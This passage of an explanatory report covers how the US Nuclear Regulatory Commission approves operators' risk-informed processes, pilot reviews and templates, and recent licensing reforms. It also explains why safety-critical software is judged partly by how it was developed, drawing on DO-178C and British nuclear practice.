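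Both approvals also required the operator to finish some work first. Vogtle's operator had developed its process on three systems, and it had to make seven listed changes to its models and methods before sorting any more systems. Exelon had to arrange peer reviews of any major upgrades to its PRA and resolve all the resulting findings before it began. It could not leave a finding open and explain why, presumably because it would later use the same model to make many decisions that the NRC would not check individually.

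### What the critics wanted the NRC to check

The NRC published a draft of the rule in May 2003 and received 26 sets of comments. State officials and public interest groups thought the agency was conceding too much to operators. They supported requiring a PRA, reviewed by the NRC, that covered accidents caused by events inside and outside the plant in every operating state. They also wanted the agency to review each operator's plan for looking after safety-related equipment of low importance before the plan took effect.

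The Commission declined to require the wider probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which few operators had at the time. It answered that operators would have to account in other ways for the hazards their PRAs left out, that the simpler methods tended to classify equipment as important, and that staff would still look at peer review results and important assumptions before approving the process. This answer is fair as long as the simpler methods are cautious about the hazards they cover.

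On the plans for looking after equipment, the Commission agreed with the industry that advance review was unnecessary and gave four reasons:

1. The requirements for sorting and for the PRA were strong enough to establish that each item was of low importance.
2. Operators had to show that any added risk was small.
3. They had to feed operating experience back into the process.
4. They remained under a general duty to keep the equipment able to do its job.

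The first reason is the strongest, since NRC staff examine the sorting method themselves. The others depend on the operator's estimates, data and maintenance. The Commission accepted that nobody could easily predict how a given reduction in care would change a part's failure rate. Some commenters pointed to data suggesting that ordinary industrial parts failed about as rarely as safety-related ones, but the Commission refused to draw a broad conclusion from one study that it had not reviewed. The case for leaving operators alone therefore relied on them noticing problems early. This is harder with equipment that stands idle until an accident, because most of the evidence comes from tests, which the operator now designs.

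Some of the best evidence for the critics came from the industry's own comments on the draft rule. Several companies thought exercising a pump or valve would be enough. One claimed the rule would remove concerns about ageing for electrical equipment in this class, and another claimed operators could drop certain leak tests without considering whether the valves would close in an accident. The Commission disagreed with all of them and wrote that it had found "significant divergence" between the industry's reading of the draft and its own expectations.

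The Commission responded by replacing detailed requirements in the rule with a statement of the result it wanted. It also required operators to care for equipment in a way consistent with the assumptions used to sort it, and to find the causes of serious faults. These changes improved the rule, but companies had already shown that they might read it too generously, and a short advance review of each operator's plan would have caught that mistake. The best argument against such a review is that staff would spend time on equipment that matters little item by item. But the Commission noted that many such items together can matter a great deal, so the critics who wanted the review seem to have had the better argument.

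### When clear criteria can replace approval

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) argued that an operator should not need a license amendment to use the rule. It cited a 1996 decision in which the Commission did not require an amendment for the operator of the Perry plant in Ohio to change its schedule for withdrawing samples of reactor material. Perry's license already allowed for changes to the schedule, and a technical standard set objective criteria for them.

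The Commission replied that no comparable criteria existed for judging a sorting process, the results of a peer review or the basis of a risk study. NRC staff would have to use professional judgment, so the decision had to be a license amendment. More generally, if a rule settles the answer, an operator can apply it and an inspector can later check whether it did so correctly, but if the answer depends on whether a model is good enough, somebody has to judge the model first.

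Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report without the NRC's approval, provided the change meets criteria that the regulation sets for every plant. If it doesn't, the operator must apply for a license amendment. The NRC doesn't have to approve a method specific to that plant beforehand.

The spray valve could come under both regulations. The plant's operator can reduce routine testing of the valve under the approved sorting process, and doesn't need a 50.59 evaluation when it first makes that change. The operator's freedom over testing and purchasing doesn't extend to the plant's design, so 50.59 applies if it wants to alter what the valve must do in an accident.

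### Calculating how long a repair may take

A panel makes the final decision in the sorting process, but some other approvals let the operator act more directly on a calculation. A plant's technical specifications usually give a fixed time for repairing a failed item, after which the operator must take further action, such as shutting down the reactor. In 2004 the NRC and the industry were working on ways to vary these times with the plant's actual risk. Operators that now have approval can calculate some of the times themselves, which the industry calls risk-informed completion times.

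The method allows a certain added probability of core damage for each repair. The operator divides this probability by the amount that the missing equipment adds to the core damage frequency to get the time available for the repair, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose the allowance is 10 in a million and the maximum is 30 days. With everything working, the plant's core damage frequency is 30 in a million per year. With a backup generator out of service, it is 130 in a million per year, an increase of 100 in a million. Dividing 10 by 100 gives a tenth of a year, or about 36 days. This exceeds the maximum, so the operator has 30 days.

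Now suppose a pump is also out of service from the start, and the frequency is 630 in a million per year. The addition is 600, and the time allowed falls to about six days. If the pump instead fails on the tenth day of the generator repair, the operator has already used about 2.7 of its allowance of 10. At the new rate, the remaining 7.3 would last a little over four days.

A fixed limit for each item could miss the danger of this combination. However, a calculated time will be too long if the PRA underestimates the added risk. If the model shows only half of the true added risk, the calculated time doubles. The NRC therefore asks more of a PRA for this purpose than for most others, and the maximum limits the damage from an undetected error in the model.

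### Approving changes to fire protection

An operator that has adopted NFPA 805 can approve some later changes to its fire protection program itself if their calculated effect on risk is small enough. NFPA 805 is a standard for risk-based fire protection programs from the National Fire Protection Association, an American body that writes fire codes. By November 2004 the NRC had issued a rule that let operators adopt the standard in place of other fire protection requirements.

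A limit on the risk added by each change doesn't limit the total. If an operator could approve any change that added less than 1 in 10 million per year to core damage frequency, a hundred changes just below the limit could add nearly 1 in 100,000 per year, about the most that the NRC normally accepts as a small increase. The sorting rule avoids this by limiting the sum. A program that limits each change separately also needs to keep a running total.

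The calculations also rely on fire PRAs, which use newly invented methods. An operator could apply its threshold perfectly and still approve a bad change because the method left out a way for fire to spread.

### Checking the work afterwards

When the NRC issued the sorting rule, it planned to inspect a sample of the plants that used it. Inspectors would concentrate on how operators sorted and looked after their most important equipment. Among less important equipment, they would look for program-wide faults and for causes that could disable many items at once. The agency would use the results to decide whether to change its regular inspections. This is a reasonable way to divide inspectors' time, since a bad maintenance practice that affects hundreds of valves matters more than a single neglected valve.

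Before the rule was final, the staff observed expert panels at volunteer plants that were trying out the industry's draft guidance. At each plant, they noted that the panel needed to consider long-term heat removal from the containment. The panels also had difficulty judging safety margins, and the staff concluded that before classifying a component, members needed to understand how the operator might change its care of that component.

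The trials took place under favorable conditions, with volunteers who knew that the regulator was present. The point about heat came up at every plant, which suggests a weakness in the guidance or training, not just a lapse by one panel. An inspector who read only one plant's records could easily have missed the pattern. After the trials, the industry revised its guidance, and the NRC moved the question of safety margins from the panels' discussion to the evaluation of how reduced care would affect risk.

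### Six parts of a process approval

The sorting rule has six parts that any process approval of this kind seems to need.

| Part | How it works in the sorting rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Approved method | The NRC reviews the sorting process, and the license ties the operator to it | The operator choosing whichever method gives the answer it wants |
| Numerical limits | The total added risk must stay small | Many harmless-looking decisions adding up |
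| Records | The operator writes down the basis for each classification before relaxing requirements | Nobody being able to reconstruct the decision later |
| Feedback | The operator reviews experience at least every two refuelling outages | Old assumptions surviving after the plant has changed |
| Sample inspection | NRC inspectors visit some of the plants | Faults that the operator has missed or explained away |
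| Return to the regulator | Changing the process requires a license amendment | The approval covering something that the NRC never examined |

The operator calculates the added risk, writes the records and collects the operating data. If it misunderstands its own equipment, all three may look satisfactory and be wrong in the same way. The operator also decides, at least at first, whether a change is large enough to take back to the NRC. After approval, the regulator learns of things the operator hasn't noticed mainly through inspection, so a process approval with few inspections depends heavily on how good the first review was.

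## How do screening, templates and pilot reviews work, and do they save time?

A good first review takes a lot of expert time, and a regulator has a limited number of experts. The NRC has tried to save their time by screening out weak applications, reusing standard documents, and reviewing applications from one or two volunteers before other companies apply, with mixed results. Standard documents seem to suit small changes that many plants want in the same form, but in the agency's best-documented pilot program, most of the later reviews took longer than the pilots.

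### Before the company applies

A company planning an unusual application can meet with NRC staff before it files. NRC's *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013) found that these meetings helped most when they covered specific topics in detail and took place early enough for the company to change its plans.

A more formal version is the readiness assessment, in which staff read a draft of the application. Under NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment* (2020), the assessment is voluntary and ideally takes place at least six months before the company files. The staff send a plan at least 30 days ahead. They then read the draft, its supporting reports and some sample calculations, while the company's specialists are available to answer questions. They share their observations with the company daily and issue a report within 45 days of finishing. A gap counts as significant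 if the staff don't expect one or two rounds of written questions to fill it.

Staff may not suggest wording or say whether the design is safe. This is sensible, because a reviewer who has helped write an application will find it harder to reject. The assessment also doesn't commit the NRC to accepting the application later.

It's hard to tell how much time these measures save. The 2013 review relied on surveys, interviews and meetings, and did not compare review times with and without early contact. Companies that volunteer might also have filed good applications anyway.

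### The acceptance review

Once an application arrives, staff decide whether it is complete enough to review. For changes at operating plants, they follow office instruction LIC-109, which the NRC first issued in May 2008. *Lessons Learned from the Pilot License Amendment Request Reviews* (Weerakkody and Lain, 2008) describes three possible outcomes. The staff can accept the application, even if it has small gaps that they can fill by asking questions later. They can find it unacceptable but let the operator supplement it. Or they can send it back if its faults are so serious that the staff can't finish the acceptance review.

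The NRC's *Acceptance Review Procedures*, a draft that preceded LIC-109, sets a goal of 30 days for most acceptance reviews. A project manager checks the formalities, and technical staff look for missing analyses. An application should fail if, for example, the change could affect how the plant copes with a burst cooling pipe and the operator has not analyzed that accident. It should also fail if it depends on another request that the NRC hasn't yet approved, and it will probably fail if the operator promises to send a necessary calculation later. When staff find a gap that the operator might be able to fill, they arrange a call within a week. As a rule of thumb, the operator should be able to supply the missing information within 10 to 15 days.

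An application normally can't rely on guidance that the staff are still reviewing. The draft made an exception for pilot plants because the point of a pilot is to test the guidance.

After accepting an application for review, the NRC can still reject it, and its staff can still ask questions. They can send formal written questions, visit the site to audit the calculations, or call the company. Companies have told the NRC that audits and calls are more efficient than written questions where feasible. The agency also wants reviewers to draft their safety evaluation before sending written questions, so that they ask only for what the draft is missing.

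New reactors get a longer acceptance review. According to the NRC, the Commission told staff in June 2007 to decide within 60 days, instead of the usual 30, whether an application for a combined license (permission to build and operate a reactor) was technically sufficient as well as complete.

### What happened when weak applications got through

By September 2009 the NRC had received applications for combined licenses covering 28 reactors at 18 sites. It had accepted some that had so many deficiencies that the staff could not set a review schedule. The agency thought at the time that this was the best way to start the first wave. In its 2013 review, the NRC concluded that accepting these applications had made the reviews less efficient and helped prolong them, and it planned to apply its acceptance criteria more strictly.

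Until December 2014, NRC staff asked whether an application contained enough information to "begin" the review. Under NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014), they ask whether it contains enough to "conduct" the review. The new test is stricter, because almost any application contains enough to begin.

The lesson is plausible, but it is also convenient for the agency because it puts much of the blame on applicants. The NRC contributed to the delays by updating the plan its reviewers follow in 2007, just as companies were preparing their applications. It was the first comprehensive update since 1981. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, examined complaints of delay in 2010 and found that neither the agency nor the industry had needlessly delayed the process.

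Stricter screening can also shift delay to before the official review begins. If a company spends six months repairing a rejected application and the NRC then reviews it in twelve, the official review time is twelve months but the company has waited eighteen, so a fair comparison has to start from the first filing.

The NRC introduced its screening procedure, LIC-109, to save time, but seven years later it was unsure whether the procedure did so. *Effectiveness Review of LIC-109 for Acceptance Reviews* (Bloom, 2015) presented a staff plan to find out whether the procedure was making reviews more efficient, and to modify or eliminate it accordingly. The agency kept the procedure, and a third revision is now in use.

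### Templates for changes that many plants want

A template works best when many plants want the same change. The NRC publishes standard technical specifications for six reactor designs, and an industry group, the Technical Specifications Task Force, proposes changes to them. NRC staff review each proposal once. If they approve it, the change becomes a "traveler", and any plant it suits can apply to adopt it.

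Under NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), each traveler comes with a model application and a model safety evaluation, the document in which the staff explain their approval. An operator adds facts about its plant, and the staff follow the model evaluation as closely as they can. Some travelers have an even faster route, in which staff only verify that the plant's design and operating conditions match those assumed in the traveler. Normally only the project manager and the branch responsible for technical specifications take part, joined by a risk analyst if the change relies on a PRA. After several approvals, the agency's lawyers may agree to stop reviewing each one. An operator that departs too far from the model goes back to the normal schedule.

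Whether a traveler saves time depends on how many plants adopt it and how long each adoption takes to review. As a hypothetical example, suppose a change takes 500 staff hours to review from scratch, a traveler takes 1,500 hours to approve, and each plant that adopts it then takes 100 hours. The traveler saves time overall once a fourth plant adopts it. If 40 plants adopt it, the staff spend 5,500 hours instead of 20,000. But if the plants differ so much that each adoption takes 450 hours, the NRC would need 30 plants to break even, and with 40 it would save only 500 hours.

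So the time saved depends mostly on how alike the plants are. Safety depends on it too, because the staff no longer re-examine the engineering for each plant. If the operator wrongly says its plant matches the traveler's assumptions, the staff may approve a change that nobody has analyzed for that plant.

### Fire protection: two pilots, then everyone else

The fire protection reviews are a good test of what pilots can do because the NRC published the dates. Operators were applying to replace their old fire rules with NFPA 805, the risk-based standard under which they may later approve some changes themselves. Shearon Harris in North Carolina and Oconee in South Carolina volunteered to go first. They applied on 29 and 30 May 2008, within a month of the NRC issuing LIC-109.

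NRC's *NFPA 805 Pilot License Amendment Request Review & Infrastructure Update* (2010) describes what happened next. The agency sent Harris the result of its acceptance review on 26 September 2008, after four months rather than 30 days, and the operator had to supplement its application in November and December. Staff audited the site in the spring of 2009 and sent formal questions in August. The operator answered them that month and filed an updated application in October. Staff sent more questions in January 2010, and the agency approved the application on 28 June, 25 months after the original filing.

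The Oconee approval took 31 months. The operator filed its application in three parts, in May 2008, October 2008 and May 2009. NRC staff finished their acceptance review in February 2009, eight months after the first filing, and sent formal questions that November. The operator planned to file a revised application in April 2010, and the NRC approved the change on 29 December 2010.

If Oconee's operator kept to that plan, both approvals came less than nine months after a revised application. Most of the wait was over before the staff had a version close to the one they approved. That delay came partly from the applicants and partly from the lack of finished guidance. The NRC didn't publish its final review plan and its revised guide for operators until December 2009, more than 18 months after the pilots applied. Its advisory committee held four sessions on the drafts between June and December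 of that year.

The pilots did improve the rules. An early version of the license condition let an operator go ahead with some riskier changes if the NRC hadn't objected within 90 days. After working on the two applications, the staff proposed dropping this provision.

The NRC allowed other plants to wait during the pilot reviews. It offered to extend its "enforcement discretion", under which it refrained from penalizing certain fire protection violations, until six months after it had approved both pilots. Weerakkody and Lain explain that the NRC would decide case by case, and that operators had to show substantial progress on work that didn't involve the PRA and list their violations and the temporary precautions they were taking. Waiting let plants avoid repeating the pilots' mistakes, but known violations could remain for longer.

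The D.C. Cook plant in Michigan applied on 1 July 2011, six months and two days after Oconee's approval, and the others followed in stages over the next few years. The dates in the table come from the NRC's *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status* (2017), which the agency last updated on 13 February of that year. Some applications cover more than one reactor.

| Year of filing | Applications | Approved by February 2017 | Median time to approval |
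|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (pilots) | 2 | 2 | 25 and 31 months |
| 2011 | 6 | 6 | 31 months |
| 2012 | 8 | 7 | 28 months |
| 2013 | 10 | 9 | 36 months |
| 2014–2015 | 2 | 1 | 32 months (one plant) |

The 23 later approvals took a median of just under 33 months. The quickest took 24 months, and the slowest, for Waterford in Louisiana, took 55. Only two were quicker than Harris, and 15 took longer than either pilot.

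Four other cases were still open. Prairie Island had been waiting for more than four years and Beaver Valley for more than three. Davis-Besse had applied in December 2015. Hatch didn't expect to apply until April 2018, and the NRC expected to decide that case in 2020, twelve years after the pilots had applied. Leaving unfinished cases out of a median makes the reviews look faster than they were. Including Prairie Island and Beaver Valley raises the median to about 34 months, whatever happened to them afterwards.

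### Why the later reviews weren't faster

In October 2008, the NRC's stated goals for the program were to share what it had learned so far, get better applications within one to three years, and reach stable rules some time after that. Faster review was not a stated goal, and the program could meet all three goals without shortening any reviews.

The most likely reason for the long reviews is a queue. During the pilots, the staff had two of these applications to review. At the end of September 2013, according to the dates in the NRC's table, they had 22. Operators had staggered their filings, but the agency had approved only one of the later applications by then. The plants that filed in 2013 also had the longest median wait, whereas you would expect shorter waits if the staff were mainly getting faster with practice. The later plants may have been harder to review, but a queue is the simpler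 explanation.

The work was also hard to copy from one plant to the next. Staff had to check every fire area in a plant and, wherever an operator wanted to keep something that broke the old rules, how much risk it added and what protection remained. Analysts were still developing the methods behind the fire PRAs that staff were reviewing. A pilot can settle how to judge a method, but staff still have to check whether a fire in a particular room at another plant would disable both of that plant's cooling pumps. The pilots may even have lengthened the later reviews by showing staff what else to ask.

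The pilots may still have saved time. Without them, the NRC might have received a dozen or more applications before it worked out what an application should contain, and each might have needed the same corrections as the first two. Staff hours or formal questions per application would measure the pilots' effect better than approval dates do.

### The 50.69 template

The industry tried to standardize applications from the start for 50.69, the rule on sorting equipment by its importance to safety. Under NEI's *Industrywide Coordinated Licensing of 10 CFR 50.69*, operators would use a standard template, and an industry committee would check their applications for consistency.

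NRC staff discussed the draft template with the industry in January 2017. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission License Amendment Requests Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.69*, a National Law Review article by the law firm Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, reports that the staff had significant objections. They were uneasy about operators using simpler methods in place of full PRAs for fires and earthquakes, and they doubted that the template's questions for expert panels were clear and rigorous enough. The industry promised to write procedures for answering the questions and invited the staff to watch the panels at work. Its committees would make sure that applications dealt with the staff's comments, but it did not expect to revise the template.

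The NRC staff thought they could finish each 50.69 review within a year, about a third of the median time for fire protection reviews, but they made that forecast before most of the applications arrived. A 50.69 review is also a smaller job, because the plant is asking the NRC to approve a method of sorting equipment rather than a whole fire protection program that includes physical changes to the plant. If the 50.69 reviews did turn out faster, the size of the job would probably explain more of the difference than the template.

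The staff also asked the industry to "meter" its applications so that dozens did not arrive at once, and planned to say how many they could handle each quarter. A template reduces the work on each application, but the same few specialists still have to read them all.

### Reviewing a design before there is a site

In Britain, a company can have a reactor design reviewed before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The process, called Generic Design Assessment, is voluntary and has three steps. First, the company agrees with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators what the assessment will cover and when it will deliver its documents. Next, the regulators examine the fundamentals of the design and look for anything that would rule it out in Britain. Finally, they assess the detailed safety case. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation.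 The operator still needs a site license and has to show that the design suits the site.

The stages let a company learn about a serious problem before it has paid for all the detailed analysis. They don't necessarily speed up approval of the first plant. The larger saving should come with the second plant, if it is the same as the first.

Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, makes this case for Britain. Bishop, who works for the safety consultancy Adelard, was responding to a task force's review of nuclear regulation. The task force had found that ONR had a good reputation for protecting safety, but that people saw the system as unnecessarily slow, inefficient and costly. Bishop thinks the most realistic short-term improvement is to license one design and build a series of plants to it, as France has done. Reviewers could then consider only siting and environmental questions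 for the rest of the series. He would prefer countries to recognize one another's approvals, but doubts they will soon because their methods differ so much. The NRC, for instance, relies more on compliance with set rules, while ONR sets goals and lets companies argue that they have met them.

American experience supports the claim about standard designs. In the NRC's 2013 review, people inside and outside the agency often praised the NRC's "design-centered" approach, in which companies planning to build the same reactor worked together and referred to the same approved design. The agency also found that reviews became less efficient when a company kept changing its design.

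### Faster reviews by order

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with caps on the fees it charges applicants for its staff's time. Under the NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), the agency sets the cap for each review when it accepts a complete application. It can raise the cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a substantial delay or a large amount of extra work that the applicant caused and could reasonably have avoided. Poor answers to the staff's questions and significant late changes to the design can both count.

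The fee cap makes the acceptance review much more important. Once the NRC accepts an application, it can't charge for overruns that aren't the applicant's fault, so it has a good reason to turn away weak applications, as it resolved to do in 2013. It also has a reason to do more of the work before acceptance, which the cap doesn't cover. But the cap gives staff a financial reason to finish, so a manager whose budget is nearly spent may decide not to ask another awkward question, even though the NRC tells staff not to compromise the rigor of a review.

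In October 2026 the agency finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licenses reuse analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, supporters included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. Commenters in favor called traditional licensing slow and expensive. Skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies from Oregon and New York. Opponents argued that secrecy rules on some of the data could hinder independent civilian oversight, and that the departments' demonstration reactors may have different risk limits and containment from commercial ones.

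The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added a passage clarifying that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before. The supporters are right that nobody needs to repeat a sound test of a pump or a fuel rod just because another department ran it. But a department's conclusion that its reactor was safe enough depends on its own safety standard, and the NRC can't simply apply that conclusion to a commercial plant near a city. This distinction will matter in practice only if the NRC's staff have time to examine how the department reached its conclusion.

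The agency has also set a timetable for hearings, in which members of the public can challenge an application. The National Law Review (2026) describes three tracks for proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. "Standard" proceedings cover the most complex applications, such as a permit to build a reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved. "Focused" proceedings include most license amendments and renewals. The NRC expects both to take roughly 11 to 13.5 months. "Expedited" proceedings, which should take less than six months, include amendments that adopt an approved traveler, so a plant that uses the template gets a faster hearing as well as a faster review.

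Spending less time on a dispute is reasonable when the staff have already examined that kind of change in general form. But the deadlines are harder on challengers than on applicants, who have had months or years to prepare. Challengers must now identify the legal requirement behind each objection and, after a set date, meet a stricter test to raise a new issue. The NRC did drop two proposals that would have made challenges harder, one to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers and another to make challengers argue the merits of an objection before the NRC had agreed to hear it.

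The agency's advisory committee is also due to lose some of its work. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that a rule published on 17 November would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews the NRC considers legally necessary, and focus it on safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The committee would no longer routinely review license renewals. It would also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and get a reply from the Commission within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

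The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the rule will focus the committee's expertise where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has said that it reflects the committee's mission. The savings are small, about $390,000 a year by one of the agency's estimates. Any loss of safety is harder to estimate. At a committee meeting on routine guidance, Dennis Bley objected to the staff dropping crane accidents from a list of hazards. The Commission can still ask the committee to look at a subject like that, but someone would first have to notice that it needed attention.

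These changes come while the NRC is losing staff. Turnover has been unusually high, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". FedScoop reports that senators at the hearing asked whether the cuts and the push for speed would lead to skipped steps.

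Supporters of the reforms can reasonably answer that an agency with fewer people needs templates and borrowed data even more, but its reviewers still have to know enough to use them well. A new reviewer can check that an operator has filled in every part of a model application, but noticing that the plant has an unusual pump arrangement and that the model doesn't fit takes more experience.

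## Why is safety-critical software judged partly by how it was made?

An engineer who has tested a steel beam under ten tons and under twelve can be fairly sure how it will behave under eleven. But a program may respond correctly to temperatures of 300 and 302 degrees and fail at 301, because a programmer made a mistake in a line that runs only at that value. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence about the inputs that nobody tried, and most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all. This is one reason regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also examine how developers write the software.

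### How long a test would have to run

Software doesn't wear out, but it can still be given a failure rate, because its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order and so its failures occur at random. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, models this by assuming that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure. The program then fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt).

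To be 95% confident that a program's true failure rate is below r per hour, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a program failing at rate r would complete it only 5% of the time. The chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−rt), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a test of about 3/r hours.

If the limit is one failure in 10,000 hours, the test takes 30,000 hours, which is nearly three and a half years on one computer or about four months on ten. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the test takes 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

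Regulators require that catastrophic failures of airliner systems occur no more than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this as probably the most frequently quoted dependability requirement. A system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many such systems.

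The arithmetic is also optimistic because it assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use and that nothing fails. If the program does fail, someone has to repair it, and the repair may introduce a worse fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, testing can then give confidence in the repaired program only through another long run without failures.

A reactor's emergency shutdown system is easier to test than an aircraft's flight controls because it has to act only when something goes wrong, so testers can count these demands instead of hours of operation. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take a little over three months. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in slow systems if they can run the tests quickly. Ashmore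 also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who only follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Testers can avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the faults they have already found. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyzed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. When they extended the trend to a level of reliability suitable for flight controls, they found that the program would need 23 repairs and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and its repair improves the program less.

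Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will very rarely fail together. As with the two backup generators in the first section, the benefit depends on independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A plausible reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

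Testers also cannot easily confirm that failures are independent in a particular system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the actual joint failure rate is one per 10 million hours, a thousand times higher than independence would suggest, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

### What DO-178C requires

Aviation authorities generally accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for approval. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published this version in 2011. Under the standard, developers assign software to one of five levels according to how much harm its failure could do. At the higher levels, they have to meet more objectives, and someone other than the author has to check more of the work.

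Developers plan their work, write down what the software must do, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code that may do something nobody asked for. Developers must also control versions, so that everyone knows which version was tested and which one is going into the aircraft.

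For the most critical software, testers also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the left and right wheels are both on the ground. Testing it with all the wheels down and then all of them up isn't enough, because a program that ignored the right wheels would pass. The testers also need a case with only the left wheels down and another with only the right wheels down.

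Complying with DO-178C does not yield a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Compliance shows that the developer worked carefully, and the authorities accept this in place of a failure rate, which nobody can measure.

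### Careful work can still produce a bad program

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but argues that the connection is too weak to show that a particular program is dependable. A factory can test a sample of bolts to learn about the rest of the batch, but a software company rarely makes the same thing twice. The report is especially critical of certification schemes that prescribe a heavier process for more critical software and imply that following it gives confidence of fewer than one failure per billion hours, and it says such claims "have no scientific basis".

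Littlewood and Strigini calculate how weak a track record is as evidence. Suppose a company has used a method n times, every product has met its target, and you knew nothing about the method beforehand. Under their model, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones and that somebody could tell whether the old products met a target of one in a billion. A good record followed by a long test without failures is better evidence than either alone, but not dramatically better in their analysis.

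A landing in Warsaw in September 1993 shows how software can do what its designers intended and still contribute to an accident. As the committee describes it, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind and slid on the wet runway for nine seconds before the pilots could use reverse thrust. The software blocked reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers had assumed would always be the case once the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing one of the pilots. The official investigators blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing but also noted the software fault. The tests for the two wheel conditions described above would not have found this fault, because the program correctly followed a bad specification.

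In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) start with the example of a baby walker, which is certified by performing precisely defined tests on the walker itself and measuring the results. They argue that software certification should also focus on the product, with techniques suited to each field and sometimes to each product.

Software is much harder to test than a baby walker, and much of the evidence about a finished program can only come from its development. The National Research Council committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties a system has and to support each claim with tests and analysis, but it thought this would rarely be feasible once the system was complete. A perfect test result is useless unless the company's records can show that the tested program is the one in the aircraft. Maibaum, who advocates product-focused certification,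 calls process evidence circumstantial at best but says that the product alone is "clearly not enough". Participants in an earlier workshop reached some agreement that certifiers need both kinds of evidence, with process evidence secondary (National Academies, *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability*, 2004).

The contrast between process and product is less sharp in practice than in the debate. Developers following DO-178C have to test the actual program, and the results are evidence about both the program and the people who wrote it. The committee cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought the main value of testing was to expose weaknesses in the programmers' methods and skills. If a module fails many tests, a conscientious team repairs it and also looks for the cause in its own methods.

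### Britain's two-part test

British nuclear regulators' principles for assessing safety systems that rely on software combine a review of how the software was made with checks of the finished product. Guerra and Sheridan (2014) quote the 2006 edition in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*. The first part, production excellence, covers development from the initial specification to the installed system. The developer must follow accepted technical standards, have an adequate quality assurance program and test every function. The second part is independent confidence-building. A team with no ties to the suppliers checks the finished software, preferably with different methods, and assesses the supplier's testing.

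The two parts overlap, because production excellence includes tests of the product and the independent team also looks at how the supplier designed and produced it. They differ more clearly in who does the work and where it starts. The supplier gathers evidence as it develops the software, whereas the independent team starts with the final version and assesses whether it is fit for its purpose.

Guerra and Sheridan, of the consultancy Adelard, assess such systems for the nuclear industry. One of their examples is a "smart" instrument, a sensor with its own software, from a maker with haphazard working methods. The instrument might pass every independent test, but because the maker doesn't control versions properly, the assessors can't tell whether the results apply to the instrument the plant will receive. Examining the maker's process would reveal this problem, which tests of the instrument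 alone would miss. It could also expose a rushed design change whose effects appear only under a rare combination of inputs.

Independent confidence-building can catch mistakes that the supplier's whole team shares. Suppose the programmers and the in-house testers both think a pressure reading is in one unit when the plant sends it in another. Their records could be flawless and all their tests could pass. Outsiders who connect the finished system to realistic plant signals would probably notice the error at once. They might also find faults that the supplier's tools introduced when turning the written code into a working program. In the Warsaw case, a team judging whether the system was fit for purpose would have been more likely to question the landing-gear rule than a team checking whether the system met its specification.

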